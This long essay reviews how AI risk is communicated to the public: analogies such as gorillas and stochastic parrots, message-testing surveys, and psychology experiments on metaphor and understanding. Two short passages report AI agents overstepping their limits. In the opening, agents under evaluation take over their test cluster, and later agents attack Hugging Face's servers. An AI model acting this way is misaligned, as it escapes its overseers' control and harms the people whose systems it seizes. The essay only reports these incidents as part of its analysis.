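Evidence about abilities and access has to come from AI itself. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, list hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as areas where AI systems could have an advantage over humanity. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also discusses an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim for a full takeover. Someone who hears this account learns what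 AI agents have managed to do and which parts of the feared takeover did not happen.

Simon's question would make a good comprehension test. One group would get the gorilla analogy, and another would get the four premises, stated plainly. If Barnett is right, the two groups would be about equally worried, but the gorilla group would give poorer explanations of why pulling the plug might not work. Nobody in this debate has reported such a test.

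Apes do provide legitimate evidence against one idea, that a machine would have to beat people at everything before it could dominate them, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it. Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. Russell replies in *Human Compatible* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, but that this does little to help them.

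Showing which abilities would count doesn't show that AI will gain them together. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), accepts that humans outdo chimpanzees across the board, but sees no reason for AI abilities to improve together as ours did. He expected a long period in which people and machines would each be better at some things. AI agents have since solved major open problems in mathematics, but a listener can infer little from this about whether they could change a minister's mind or keep a power station running.

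### Machine gods, parrots and storybooks

In 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that accepting the coming "machine god" after this was like accepting Jesus after he had returned to earth on a gleaming cloud. Henry Farrell, who teaches international affairs at Johns Hopkins University, objected that every metaphor leaves out information, and that this one leaves out what people most need now. Once people believe a god is coming, the only question left is whether it will bring paradise or destruction.

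Farrell also gives a rough calculation using three probabilities: that greater-than-human intelligence is possible (p₁), that high intelligence can't exist without strong intentions of its own (p₂), and that current designs lead to superintelligence (p₃). He rates p₁ as extremely high and the other two as very low, so the product of all three is very low. With invented values of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1, it is just under 1%.

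The weak point is p₂, which concerns whether *every* highly intelligent system must have intentions. The danger can arise if only *some* do, and companies are building agents to pursue goals. Barak draws the same distinction. He writes that an AI resembling an individual creature will no doubt exist eventually, but he doubts that most strong AI systems will be like that. If p₂ instead stood for the chance that someone builds a highly intelligent system that pursues goals, and a reader put it at 0.8, the product would be 7.6%. Farrell calls his three conditions only the most obvious case for worry and grants that he may be wrong.

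His alternative predates the quarrel with Aaronson. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A language model compresses a large body of text, much as a market price compresses many details about production and demand into one number. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. The comparison raises questions that the gorilla analogy would not, such as whether the models will make culture more uniform, since they are most accurate about what is most common, how the money will be divided between people who write things and companies that distribute them, and what will do for AI what libel law did for print.

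Describing AI as a social technology is still a comparison, and it has gaps too. Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models are no more intelligent agents than library card catalogues were, but a language model, unlike a card catalogue, can break into a company's servers. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi called it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

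Later in 2026, Farrell and Shalizi used a new metaphor for agents in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They liken modern AI, which they call "neither god nor mechanical bird", to the epics of illiterate Yugoslav singers, who remixed stock heroes and fights at every performance instead of memorising thousands of lines. A model remixes what people have written, and an agent then acts out the result. During an attack on the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, one agent apparently paused, then rejoined when another posted the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Farrell and Shalizi describe this as a jump to a different narrative track.

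The storybook image is not comforting, and its authors end by suggesting that we start praying to survive. But unlike the god, it lets researchers make a prediction. If agents act out roles they have absorbed from text, changing the text or the instructions should change what they do.

The "mechanical bird" is the stochastic parrot, a metaphor for a language model as something that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Barak compares two sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to show how the metaphor falsely reassures people. The loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word or word fragment, was 1.97 for the smaller model and 1.73 for the larger. The probability a model assigns to the right word or fragment is roughly e^(−L), so it rose from about 14% to 17.7%. Accuracy on three-digit subtraction rose from 9.2% to 94.2%, whereas someone reasoning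 from the metaphor would have expected only a slight improvement.

### Hanson's 59 categories

Farrell would like people to use more comparisons, not replace them all with his own. An exercise by the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to agree. People usually make predictions about something new by placing it in a familiar category. Hanson points out that this can fail when the new thing fits an unusually wide range of categories, because people who start from different ones can reach quite different conclusions.

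He listed 59 abstractions that might apply to human-level AI and asked five language models to score each from 0 to 100 for how well it matches such AI and for how much we know about things of that kind. He ranked them by the product of the two scores. To take invented figures, "alien mind" might score 90 for match but only 10 for knowledge, since nobody has met an alien, and the product would be 900. An abstraction that scored 50 on both would get 2,500. So an abstraction can match very well and still be nearly useless for prediction if we know little about things of that kind.

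Hanson also asked the models which abstractions people who expect an AI catastrophe rely on most. The top nine were not especially high in the ranking. This is thin evidence against those people, because the scores are judgments from five language models that were probably trained on much of the same text. Hanson says people start from a category and reason to a forecast, but the exercise doesn't show that they do. They could equally start with the forecast and pick a category to suit it, as Barnett suspects they do with the chimpanzee analogy.

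### Whether any description is free of analogy

Barnett advises people to stop relying on analogies and argue from the details of AI instead. Several readers replied that nobody can avoid analogies, citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that people cannot think a single thought without them. Someone who hears that AI "runs on computer chips" will draw on their experience of other things that run on chips, some of which will be misleading. "System" suggests parts that somebody arranged for a purpose. "Tool" suggests an object that sits idle until someone uses it, which is a poor description of an agent that works through the night. Researchers' terms, such as "reward" and "attention", also come from human life but mean something different in a neural network.

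One reader made the same criticism of Barnett, who had written that he expected AIs to be "born directly into our society" and shaped to fill human roles. The reader objected that this brings children to mind, and children rarely grow up to wipe out their parents. Barnett replied that he had meant the passage to be evocative, not as an argument. That is fair, but he had still used a comparison to convey his view.

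The reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban analogies, which Barnett says he does not, but it doesn't justify any particular analogy. All words create expectations, but some create far more than others. A listener can infer very little from "system", and so can't go far wrong. The same listener might infer from the gorilla analogy that machines will want our land, that they will bear us no ill will and that resistance is hopeless, and a speaker would need separate evidence for each claim.

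Some of Barnett's critics suggest judging the speaker's point, whatever the comparison. Readers accept a physics textbook that compares electromagnetic fields to shaking strings because they can see which behaviour the two share. A vague hedge such as Russell's "sort of like" helps less, because listeners learn that the comparison is imperfect but not where it fails. Barak recommends saying "this aspect of AI is like X". Instead of "AI is like a pandemic", which leaves the audience to guess at the resemblance, a speaker could say that AI is advancing exponentially and that COVID-19 taught governments to act early against exponential growth. The audience can then ask whether AI is advancing exponentially.

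The gorilla comparison can be repaired in the same manner:

Gorillas are stronger than we are, but we decide how much forest they keep, because we can plan, cooperate and build things. An AI system that was much better than us at planning and persuasion, and had access to money and computer networks, might likewise come to decide things that matter to us. The analogy doesn't show whether anyone will build such a system, what it would aim at, or whether we could switch it off.

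This takes about half a minute to say, while the bare comparison takes a few seconds, and listeners will probably drop the last sentence when they repeat it. Barak notes that some people who coined metaphors for AI were well aware of the metaphors' limits, but that others over-interpreted them anyway.

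## The case for aiming at motivation first

Barnett worries that analogies leave listeners alarmed by a picture they can't check. Some campaigners would accept that if the alarm leads people to act. Citizens vote, sign petitions and write to their representatives about many things they couldn't explain in detail, and these campaigners see AI as no different. Someone who demands independent testing of AI models has done what the campaign needs, even if they think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. On this view, an analogy succeeds if it makes people more willing to act, even if they would do poorly on a comprehension test.

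Aiming at motivation means giving people hope as well as alarm, not frightening them as much as possible. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* warns that alarm with no source of hope leaves people hopeless, and suggests telling them that they can write to their elected representatives. Similarly, John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to general audiences, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than that they can make a difference.

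*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the political argument. Most people tell pollsters they favour strong rules on AI, but few treat the matter as urgent. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. While an issue ranks that low, elites and institutions largely decide the outcome. Persuading more people to support regulation would therefore change little unless they cared enough that politicians could lose votes over it.

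### Health advice without the biology

People wash their hands without knowing how soap breaks up a virus, and smokers quit without knowing what smoke does to a lung cell. Health campaigns would have saved far fewer lives if they had waited for the public to learn the biology. By the same reasoning, AI campaigns shouldn't have to wait for the public to learn how AI works. In this analogy, the public is the patient, AI researchers are the doctors, and supporting regulation is like following medical advice.

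The analogy depends on expert agreement backed by evidence, which patients rarely have to think about. Nearly all doctors give the same advice about smoking, and they can point to decades of death records. AI researchers have no such record for extinction, and they disagree about the risk. Trippenbach and colleagues write that leading experts support the case for existential risk, but also that surveys find experts consider a catastrophe unlikely. Both can be true, because even a small chance of losing everything may deserve a strong warning. But a listener who trusts the experts still doesn't know how much to give up to avoid a catastrophe.

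How much experts' disagreement about the probability of catastrophe matters depends on what the campaign asks for. Let p be that probability, r the fraction of it that a measure would remove, L the loss and c the measure's cost. The measure is worth its cost if p·r·L > c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts' estimates of p run from 0.1% to 10% and that each of two measures would remove a tenth of the risk. Each measure's expected benefit is then between 0.01% and 1% of L. A testing rule that costs 0.001% of L is worth having whichever expert is right. A long halt to AI development that costs 0.5% of L is worth having only if the more worried experts are right, so a voter who can't judge between the experts has no good basis for supporting or opposing it.

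It is also unclear how much people defer to experts on this subject. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa found that negative messages raised support for regulation, but whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them made little difference. If people were deferring to experts, the scientist should have had more influence.

### Why warnings of extinction may not move people

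Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State. They asked why years of public warnings about extinction hadn't produced a mass movement, and named three psychological barriers.

People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview, so they play down or reject the message. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch their attention and then provoke them to dismiss the warning.

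People are also bad at judging exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months is 4 times as large after a year and about a million times as large after ten. Someone who extends the first year's growth in a straight line would expect it to be only 31 times as large by then. A scenario in which AI speeds up its own development seems unrealistic to that person.

The last barrier is that listeners can't connect the danger to their own lives. People engage more with information, and remember it better, when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* help people picture one, but they also make the subject look like fiction.

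Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took these theories from research on other subjects and have no experiment showing that they apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion although it was about mass death in a nuclear war. They attribute its effect to viewers having seen the images of Hiroshima and, in many cases, lived through the Second World War. This reconciles the film's effect with the barrier about personal experience but not with the one about death, since the film also reminded viewers of death.

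Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after well-publicised warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The timing suggests a link, but they note that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting activism.

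### A contest between 18 messages

To find out what might work better, they surveyed 1,063 US adults in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

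This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents people from giving everything top marks. A simple score for a message is (B − W)/N, where B and W are the numbers of times respondents picked it as best and worst, and N is the number of times it appeared.

Messages about jobs came first. Messages about children also did very well and scored the most consistently. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

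The ranking can't support Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores must balance out around zero, and some theme must finish last even if all 18 messages would get people to sign a petition. To support that conclusion, the study would have needed a comparison group that read no message, or a question about whether each message would motivate the respondent at all.

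The small number of messages is a bigger problem than the number of people is. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), but each theme was tested with only three messages. One mental-health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average, which was zero without it. A different third message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

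Respondents also only said what would motivate them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme, jobs, may therefore produce more worry than action.

A British trial supports part of the ranking. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, describes testing 11 arguments in a randomised trial with 3,467 participants. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a tech founder's essay on LessWrong, environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, jobs 58 and extinction 14. The American test didn't include the environment, so jobs may have mobilised people most there only because a stronger theme was missing. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real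 petition, so this trial measured action as well as stated willingness.

The essay also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants, in which stories about existential risk did raise concern about catastrophe. The two results are compatible, since people can be concerned without acting. The essay also makes an exception for lawmakers, since ControlAI won over more than a hundred British parliamentarians with warnings about extinction.

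Trippenbach and colleagues did not test analogies. They compared themes, as well as tactics such as stressing a risk, citing a consensus, pointing to what other people think and telling a story. The therapist message puts a chatbot in a human role, but that is at most a metaphor. So their test can't show whether an analogy would have helped the messages on existential risk. It also didn't measure comprehension.

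In a pilot study by Noah C. Wilson, people read a three-minute article based on Cotra's analogy between humanity and an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't easily tell applicants who want to help from flatterers and thieves, because all of them can behave well in an interview. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were similarly more supportive of federal regulation. That is a strong response to a message about catastrophe, but the article also explained superintelligence, so the analogy may not be the cause.

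### The audiences the paper recommends

Trippenbach and colleagues also used the five-country survey to look for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. For each of 15 pairs of opposed statements, respondents marked where they stood between the two. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together into fewer, independent dimensions, then fitted a statistical model of the population as a set of overlapping clusters. They chose 20 clusters using the formula BIC = −2 log L̂ + k log n, where L̂ measures how well the model fits, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better, so extra parameters are justified only if they improve the fit enough to offset the increase in k log n.

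They recommend two of the resulting groups. Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, use AI eagerly, protest more than average and fear for their white-collar jobs. World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million, are somewhat older and wealthier. They feel safer in their jobs but worry about future generations, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in warfare.

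The segments describe who is worried and politically active, but they don't show what would persuade either group. The message test used a separate American sample, and its results are broken down by traits such as age, sex and vote.

### Concern that can change direction

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to keep catastrophe in mind. They hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to pre-release testing, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce larger risks. Focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) likewise favoured a story that moves from current harms to future catastrophe. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the pressure could produce only age limits for chatbots.

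Transformer reports that the commentator Anton Leicht fears a popular movement would end up dropping existential risk, because the demands that draw a crowd don't necessarily make good policy. People who don't understand the larger problem are unlikely to notice if it does. An age limit, for example, gives worried parents most of what they asked for but does nothing to help engineers correct a powerful system. The LessWrong essay answers this concern with a division of labour, in which the public makes the issue impossible to ignore and experts write the rules. That could work, but only if the public keeps trusting those experts when a company's own experts recommend something milder.

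Alarm can also lead people to want the opposite of what the speaker intended. Someone who has learned only that AI is like nuclear weapons might conclude that their own country should build it first. They understand that AI is powerful, but not that a misaligned system could harm the people who built it. Understanding the risk doesn't guarantee the intended response either. Transformer notes that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a long and careful warning, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

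Concern without understanding may also be easier to dispel. Suppose a company announces that its model no longer misbehaves in tests. A listener who knows that models with different aims can all do well on tests has a reason to ask further questions, while one who was merely frightened has little reason to stay concerned. Researchers could check this by showing people such an announcement a few weeks after the original message and measuring whose concern falls.

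There is also an ethical objection, and it applies to some of the paper's own advice. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues say that a publicised suicide can lead people to overestimate how often such deaths happen, but they still recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". Although the stories are true, campaigners who use them this way benefit from a mistake they can foresee, and a supporter who found out could reasonably feel manipulated. Saying how rare the deaths are would remove most of the problem, but would probably make the campaign less effective.

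A doctor may tell a patient to stop smoking without explaining why, but has to give the real reasons if the patient asks. This health analogy suggests that a campaign can fairly use a short, stirring message if a fuller explanation is available and supports the same conclusion. A child safety campaign whose organizers privately care more about extinction would meet this standard if its proposed rule really protected children.

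### Scoring opinions or understanding

In 2022, *USD20k in prizes AI safety arguments competition* set off a dispute over these questions. The organisers offered $20,000 for paragraphs and one-liners of up to 25 words that would convince policymakers, technology executives or AI researchers that AI risk is real and important. They promised to judge entries on both effectiveness and soundness, and to reject misleading ones.

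Among the entries that were analogies, one compared AI's growth to a virus. This might overcome two of the barriers Trippenbach and colleagues list, since most people have lived through a pandemic and seen what repeated doubling does. Another analogy had two versions. The first called corporations superhuman intelligences that we tell to do what shareholders want, with results we don't always like, and the second said the same of governments and voters. Both convey that instructions can go wrong when something powerful carries them out. But depending on the version, a listener might come away wanting to restrict companies or the state.

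A commenter complained that the contest's organisers were paying for one-sided arguments optimised to be convincing rather than true, though he allowed that the contest might still be worthwhile. Others suggested giving half the money to arguments against AI risk, or paying for refutations of the entries. Defenders replied that the aim was to spread a conclusion, not to reopen it, and that every movement employs people to write slogans. One critic answered that the same reasoning would excuse anything movements commonly do, including expelling dissidents.

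The complaint included a suggestion to reward fast, memorable communication instead of persuasion, and someone asked how a judge could score that. A judge can easily score persuasion by showing an argument to a group and measuring how far their concern rises on a five-point scale. Another commenter proposed a multiple-choice version of the Intellectual Turing Test, in which people try to answer questions the way someone with a particular view would. An entry would score well if its readers could predict the answers of people worried about AI risk.

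For example, a question might ask how a worried person would react to news that a model had passed every safety test. One option could be that the model is secretly full of hatred, and another that the tests can't rule out an unintended aim. Both are gloomy, so a reader who has picked up only the mood can't tell which to choose. To correct for guessing, a judge can convert the share of right answers, s, to (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), where k is the number of options per question. If readers got 55% right with four options, the corrected score would be 40%.

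A sceptic could get full marks without changing their mind, so the test separates understanding from agreement. But people worried about AI risk disagree among themselves, so the questions would have to cover points on which nearly all of them agree. Readers could also pass by perfectly reproducing a mistaken view. The commenter expected the test to favour arguments that persuade only if the ideas behind them are correct, but that assumes newcomers can spot the errors in an idea once they can use it.

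The commenter added that people may lose interest before they have learned enough to pass. He suggested that judges could instead reward short arguments that lead people to look into the details. The organisers announced the results in *USD20k in bounties for AI safety public materials* and offered another $20,000, this time for explainers of AI safety concepts that the public could understand.

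## What experiments on other subjects show about metaphor, learning and persuasion

Psychologists have tested analogies and metaphors about many topics other than AI. Participants read about tumours, magma, greenhouse gases or crime, and then had to solve a puzzle, sit a test or choose a policy. Most of these experiments measured either learning or persuasion, and very few measured both.

### The general and the tumour

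The best-known experiments on learning use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that a doctor can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet.

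In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that a large force would set off the mines and a small group would not. The general therefore sends a small group down each road, and the whole army meets at the fortress. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the roads to the directions from which a doctor could aim them.

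| What students had before the puzzle | Found the solution | Students |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 8% | 50 |
| The story among two unrelated ones, no hint | 20% | 15 |
| The story alone, no hint | 41% | 17 |
| The story to reread, with a hint to use it | 76% | 47 |
| The story among two unrelated ones, with a hint | 92% | 12 |

These figures come from three experiments and include partial solutions, so small differences between rows mean little. But the 20% and the 92% come from the same experiment, in which students were randomly assigned to get a hint or not. The hint was a single sentence saying that one of the earlier stories might help. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well, so the students without the hint knew what they needed but mostly didn't use it. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those 15 students had noticed the connection and applied it.

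Someone who explains AI risk by saying "AI systems are grown, like plants" is already giving the hint, because listeners hear what to compare with what. They might therefore do well on a test straight after the talk. But suppose that two weeks later they read an article that doesn't mention plants, about a chatbot that still flatters people after the company told it to stop. These results suggest that most listeners wouldn't think of the plant analogy, even if they could still repeat it. A researcher who wants to measure transfer should ask about a case like this without reminding people of the talk, and should expect low scores.

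The story also narrowed the range of solutions students proposed. Those who read no story proposed an average of 2.12 solutions other than the converging rays, while those who read about the general and had the hint proposed 1.17. In the first group, 28% suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% in the second. An audience that has learned to think of AI as a weapon may similarly be slow to think of remedies unrelated to weapons, such as making developers liable for damage.

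A poor analogy can suggest a poor solution too. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and some proposed sending small groups down one road, one after another. Of those students, 42% went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. This wouldn't work, because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour. But students were supposed to write down every idea, including ones they later rejected, so some may have seen the flaw.

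These results don't show that an analogy teaches better than a plain explanation. Along with an analogy, the story about the general gave students the idea of splitting up a force and reuniting it at the target, which the students who read no story had never encountered.

Success on the tumour puzzle may not carry over to AI. A student can check the converging-rays solution against the facts given in the puzzle, including that weak rays are harmless, but nobody can check in the same way whether people's relation to a superintelligent machine would be like gorillas' relation to people. A listener who draws every intended inference from the gorilla analogy understands what a worried speaker believes, but people still dispute whether that belief is true.

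### Two stories and a question

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) report later experiments in which they tried to help students draw a general lesson from a single story. They had students summarise the story, told them the underlying principle, or showed them a diagram of it. None of this helped much. Students who read two stories and described how they were alike often worked out the principle for themselves, and the better their description, the more likely they were to solve the next problem. Stating the principle or showing the diagram also helped a lot when students had two stories.

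Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether two stories help simply by giving students more information. They gave two groups the same pair of stories, one about the general and one about a fire chief whose crew throws water on a blaze from all sides at once. One group wrote down the similarities between the stories, while the other only read and summarised them. Without any hint, 47% of the first group solved the tumour puzzle, compared with 16% of the second. Each group had just 19 students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference was statistically significant.

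The benefit of comparing two stories didn't last. With half an hour and an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the puzzle, 11% of those who had compared two stories solved it unaided, against 10% of those who hadn't. After a week the figures were 7% and 6%, about what one would expect from people who had read no story. Many students still remembered the story after a week but didn't connect it to the puzzle, since a hint raised the figures to 47% and 38%. Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got better unaided results after a week by using three stories, asking detailed questions about them and rewording the puzzle to emphasize what it had in common with the stories.

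These experiments give another reason to use several analogies for one point, as some outreach workers advise, provided that listeners compare the analogies themselves. A speaker might describe how people's taste for sugar outlived its usefulness, then describe a call centre that pays staff per call and finds them hanging up on difficult customers, and ask what the two have in common. Someone who answers that a reward can encourage something other than what it was meant to has stated the idea generally enough that it could apply to a chatbot. This method suits a briefing better than a poster because it needs time for the question.

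### The greenhouse effect as a greenhouse

In *The differential effects of metaphor on comprehensibility and comprehension of environmental concepts*, Reijnierse, Brugman and Droog (2025) report an experiment that resembles reading a leaflet more closely than solving a laboratory puzzle does. They recruited 580 British adults online and analysed the answers of 510, after dropping people who failed an attention check or spent an implausibly short or long time on the text.

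Each person read an invented encyclopedia entry of about 220 words on the greenhouse effect, the carbon footprint or greenwashing (advertising that makes a company look greener than it is). Each entry had three versions. One extended the metaphor already in the name, so the greenhouse effect entry compared the atmosphere to a garden greenhouse and extra gas to extra insulation. Another mixed unrelated metaphors, such as a blanket and an orchestra. The third explained the same facts in plain terms. About half of the text was identical in all three.

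Afterwards, readers rated how easy the text was and how well they understood it, then filled in the blanks in five sentences about the subject.

| | One extended metaphor | Mixed metaphors | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of the text (1–7) | 5.35 | 5.07 | 4.94 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 5.44 | 5.18 | 5.02 |
| Test score (0–5) | 3.08 | 3.05 | 3.30 |

In the experiment by Reijnierse and colleagues, readers of the extended metaphor felt they understood more than readers of the plain text did. The difference was 0.42 points (about 0.4 standard deviations), which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. Readers of the plain text scored slightly higher on the test, though the differences between the three versions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). People who felt they had understood more didn't score reliably higher.

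Participants reported their environmental concern only before reading the text, so the experiment can't show whether the text changed their attitudes, or whether those who felt they understood more also became more willing to act.

If the result holds for AI, readers of a text that extends "grown, not built" into soil, water and gardeners should feel better informed than readers of a plain text, but they should not do better on questions that both texts answer. The outcome could differ for AI, though. Filling in a blank (greenhouse gases contribute to the *warming* of the atmosphere) tests fairly shallow comprehension, and a metaphor might help more when people have to reason about a new case. Even the plain entries in the experiment had metaphors in their titles. The participants also knew a good deal about sustainability already, whereas most people are less familiar with how AI models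 are trained than with carbon footprints.

Researchers would also find it harder to write a fair test about AI than about climate change. "Warming" is the correct answer whatever a reader thinks of climate policy. Researchers could write questions with similarly settled answers about how developers train a model, but not about whether people will lose control of AI.

Other experiments on whether analogies help explain climate change have had mixed results. Reijnierse and colleagues describe one in which people read a comparison between carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and water in a bathtub. They were better than others at estimating how far emissions would have to change to stabilise the situation, although most still got it wrong. Students who read the comparison were also more likely to say that we need to act now, but Australians in a broader sample were not. This is one of the few experiments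 to measure both understanding and motivation. In a different experiment, people who read a comparison between the greenhouse effect and a car parked in the sun did worse on a test than people who read a text without it.

The difference may be due to how closely each analogy matches the inference people had to make. The amount of water in a bath changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, and so does the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In both cases, the level keeps rising as long as more comes in than goes out, even if the inflow slows, which many people get wrong about emissions. A parked car with its windows up gets hot largely because the warm air can't escape, whereas greenhouse gases absorb and re-emit infrared radiation. Someone who reasons carefully from the car could get the mechanism wrong.

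By that standard, the evolution analogy should teach its narrow point about training better than the gorilla comparison teaches why an off switch might fail.

### Feeling that one understands

A metaphor may raise felt understanding without raising test scores partly because of how people judge their knowledge of familiar things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported 12 studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated how well they understood devices such as toilets and sewing machines, wrote out how each one works, and then rated themselves again. Their ratings fell considerably after they tried to explain the devices, and fell further after a question about the mechanism. People were especially overconfident about devices whose parts they could see.

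The sources of analogies tend to be familiar, visible things. *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025) tested whether people's feeling of knowing a familiar thing carries over to the subject being explained, even when their knowledge does not. In the study, 61 students read short statements about geology, for example that magma rises because it is less dense than solid rock. Half read versions with an analogy, in this case that oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing. The students then rated how likely they would be to understand a short text on the subject. Ratings averaged 3.45 out of 5 with analogies and 2.96 without, and none of the 37 statements had a lower average with its analogy.

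In a second experiment, 54 other students read the same sentences put back into textbook passages of about 1,000 words. This time the analogies made no overall difference to students' predicted or actual test scores. Scores were lower with the analogies on two of the six topics, but with so few students that could be chance. Students overestimated their scores by an average of 1.19 questions out of 5.

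So a single sentence with an analogy made people more confident, while a long passage seems to have diluted the effect. Reading "AI is grown, not built" in a headline is like reading the single sentence, while reading a whole chapter about it is closer to reading the long passage, and may leave people no more confident than the plain version would. But geology students know that a textbook has right answers and that a test may follow, whereas people reading about AI often hear that even its developers don't fully understand it, which might limit their confidence.

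These geology analogies did not explain which parts of the two things being compared correspond. Griffin and colleagues cite a count of 874 analogies in geoscience teaching materials, 81% of which left out this explanation. Such analogies generally produce poor results. An experiment presented in April 2026, *Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience*, found that they lowered students' comprehension and made students judge their own comprehension less accurately.

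Fuller analogies can work better. In one experiment in *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018), a worked-out analogy ran through each of six science texts, and the 98 students scored higher with the analogies than without them. The researchers had left out a text that compared the atom to the solar system, because it was the only one whose analogy seemed not to help in an earlier experiment.

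The gain may have come from repetition rather than from the comparison. For example, all students read in the weather text that air moves from high pressure to low pressure. Those given the analogy, about letting air out of a balloon, read this two more times, and one of the sample test questions was where air always moves from. Anyone who tests an AI analogy against plain text will face the same problem, because explaining how the analogy matches AI means repeating the main point.

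In the same experiment, Wiley and colleagues also had each student predict a score for every topic, then calculated how closely the predictions followed the actual scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the student knew exactly which topics had gone well. Nearly two-thirds of the students had judged their understanding by surface features such as how interesting a text was. Among those who had also read analogies, the average correlation was negative, so they tended to do worse on the topics they thought they had understood better. Students who asked themselves whether they could explain the process weren't misled by the analogies.

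In a follow-up, all 100 students read analogies. Those asked to consider whether they could explain each process to a friend judged their understanding more accurately than those who went by ease and interest. This method is easy to copy. Before asking people how well they understand AI risk, a researcher or speaker could have them explain, in a few sentences, why engineers can't simply delete a model's unwanted behavior. If Rozenblit and Keil's result carries over, many will then give a lower, more accurate rating.

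### Crime as a beast or a virus

The most widely discussed experiments on metaphor and policy come from Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), they gave people a short report on rising crime in an imaginary American city. The report began by describing crime as either a wild beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it. When asked what the city should do, most people in both groups favoured enforcement, such as more police, but the virus group was more likely than the beast group to propose social reform instead. The effect also appeared when the two reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus".

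The design is unusually clean because changing one word leaves the facts the same. But everybody read a metaphor, so the experiment shows that the two metaphors lead people to prefer different policies without showing whether either persuades more than plain language. It also measured only policy preferences, which count as motivation, and didn't test whether readers had learned anything about crime.

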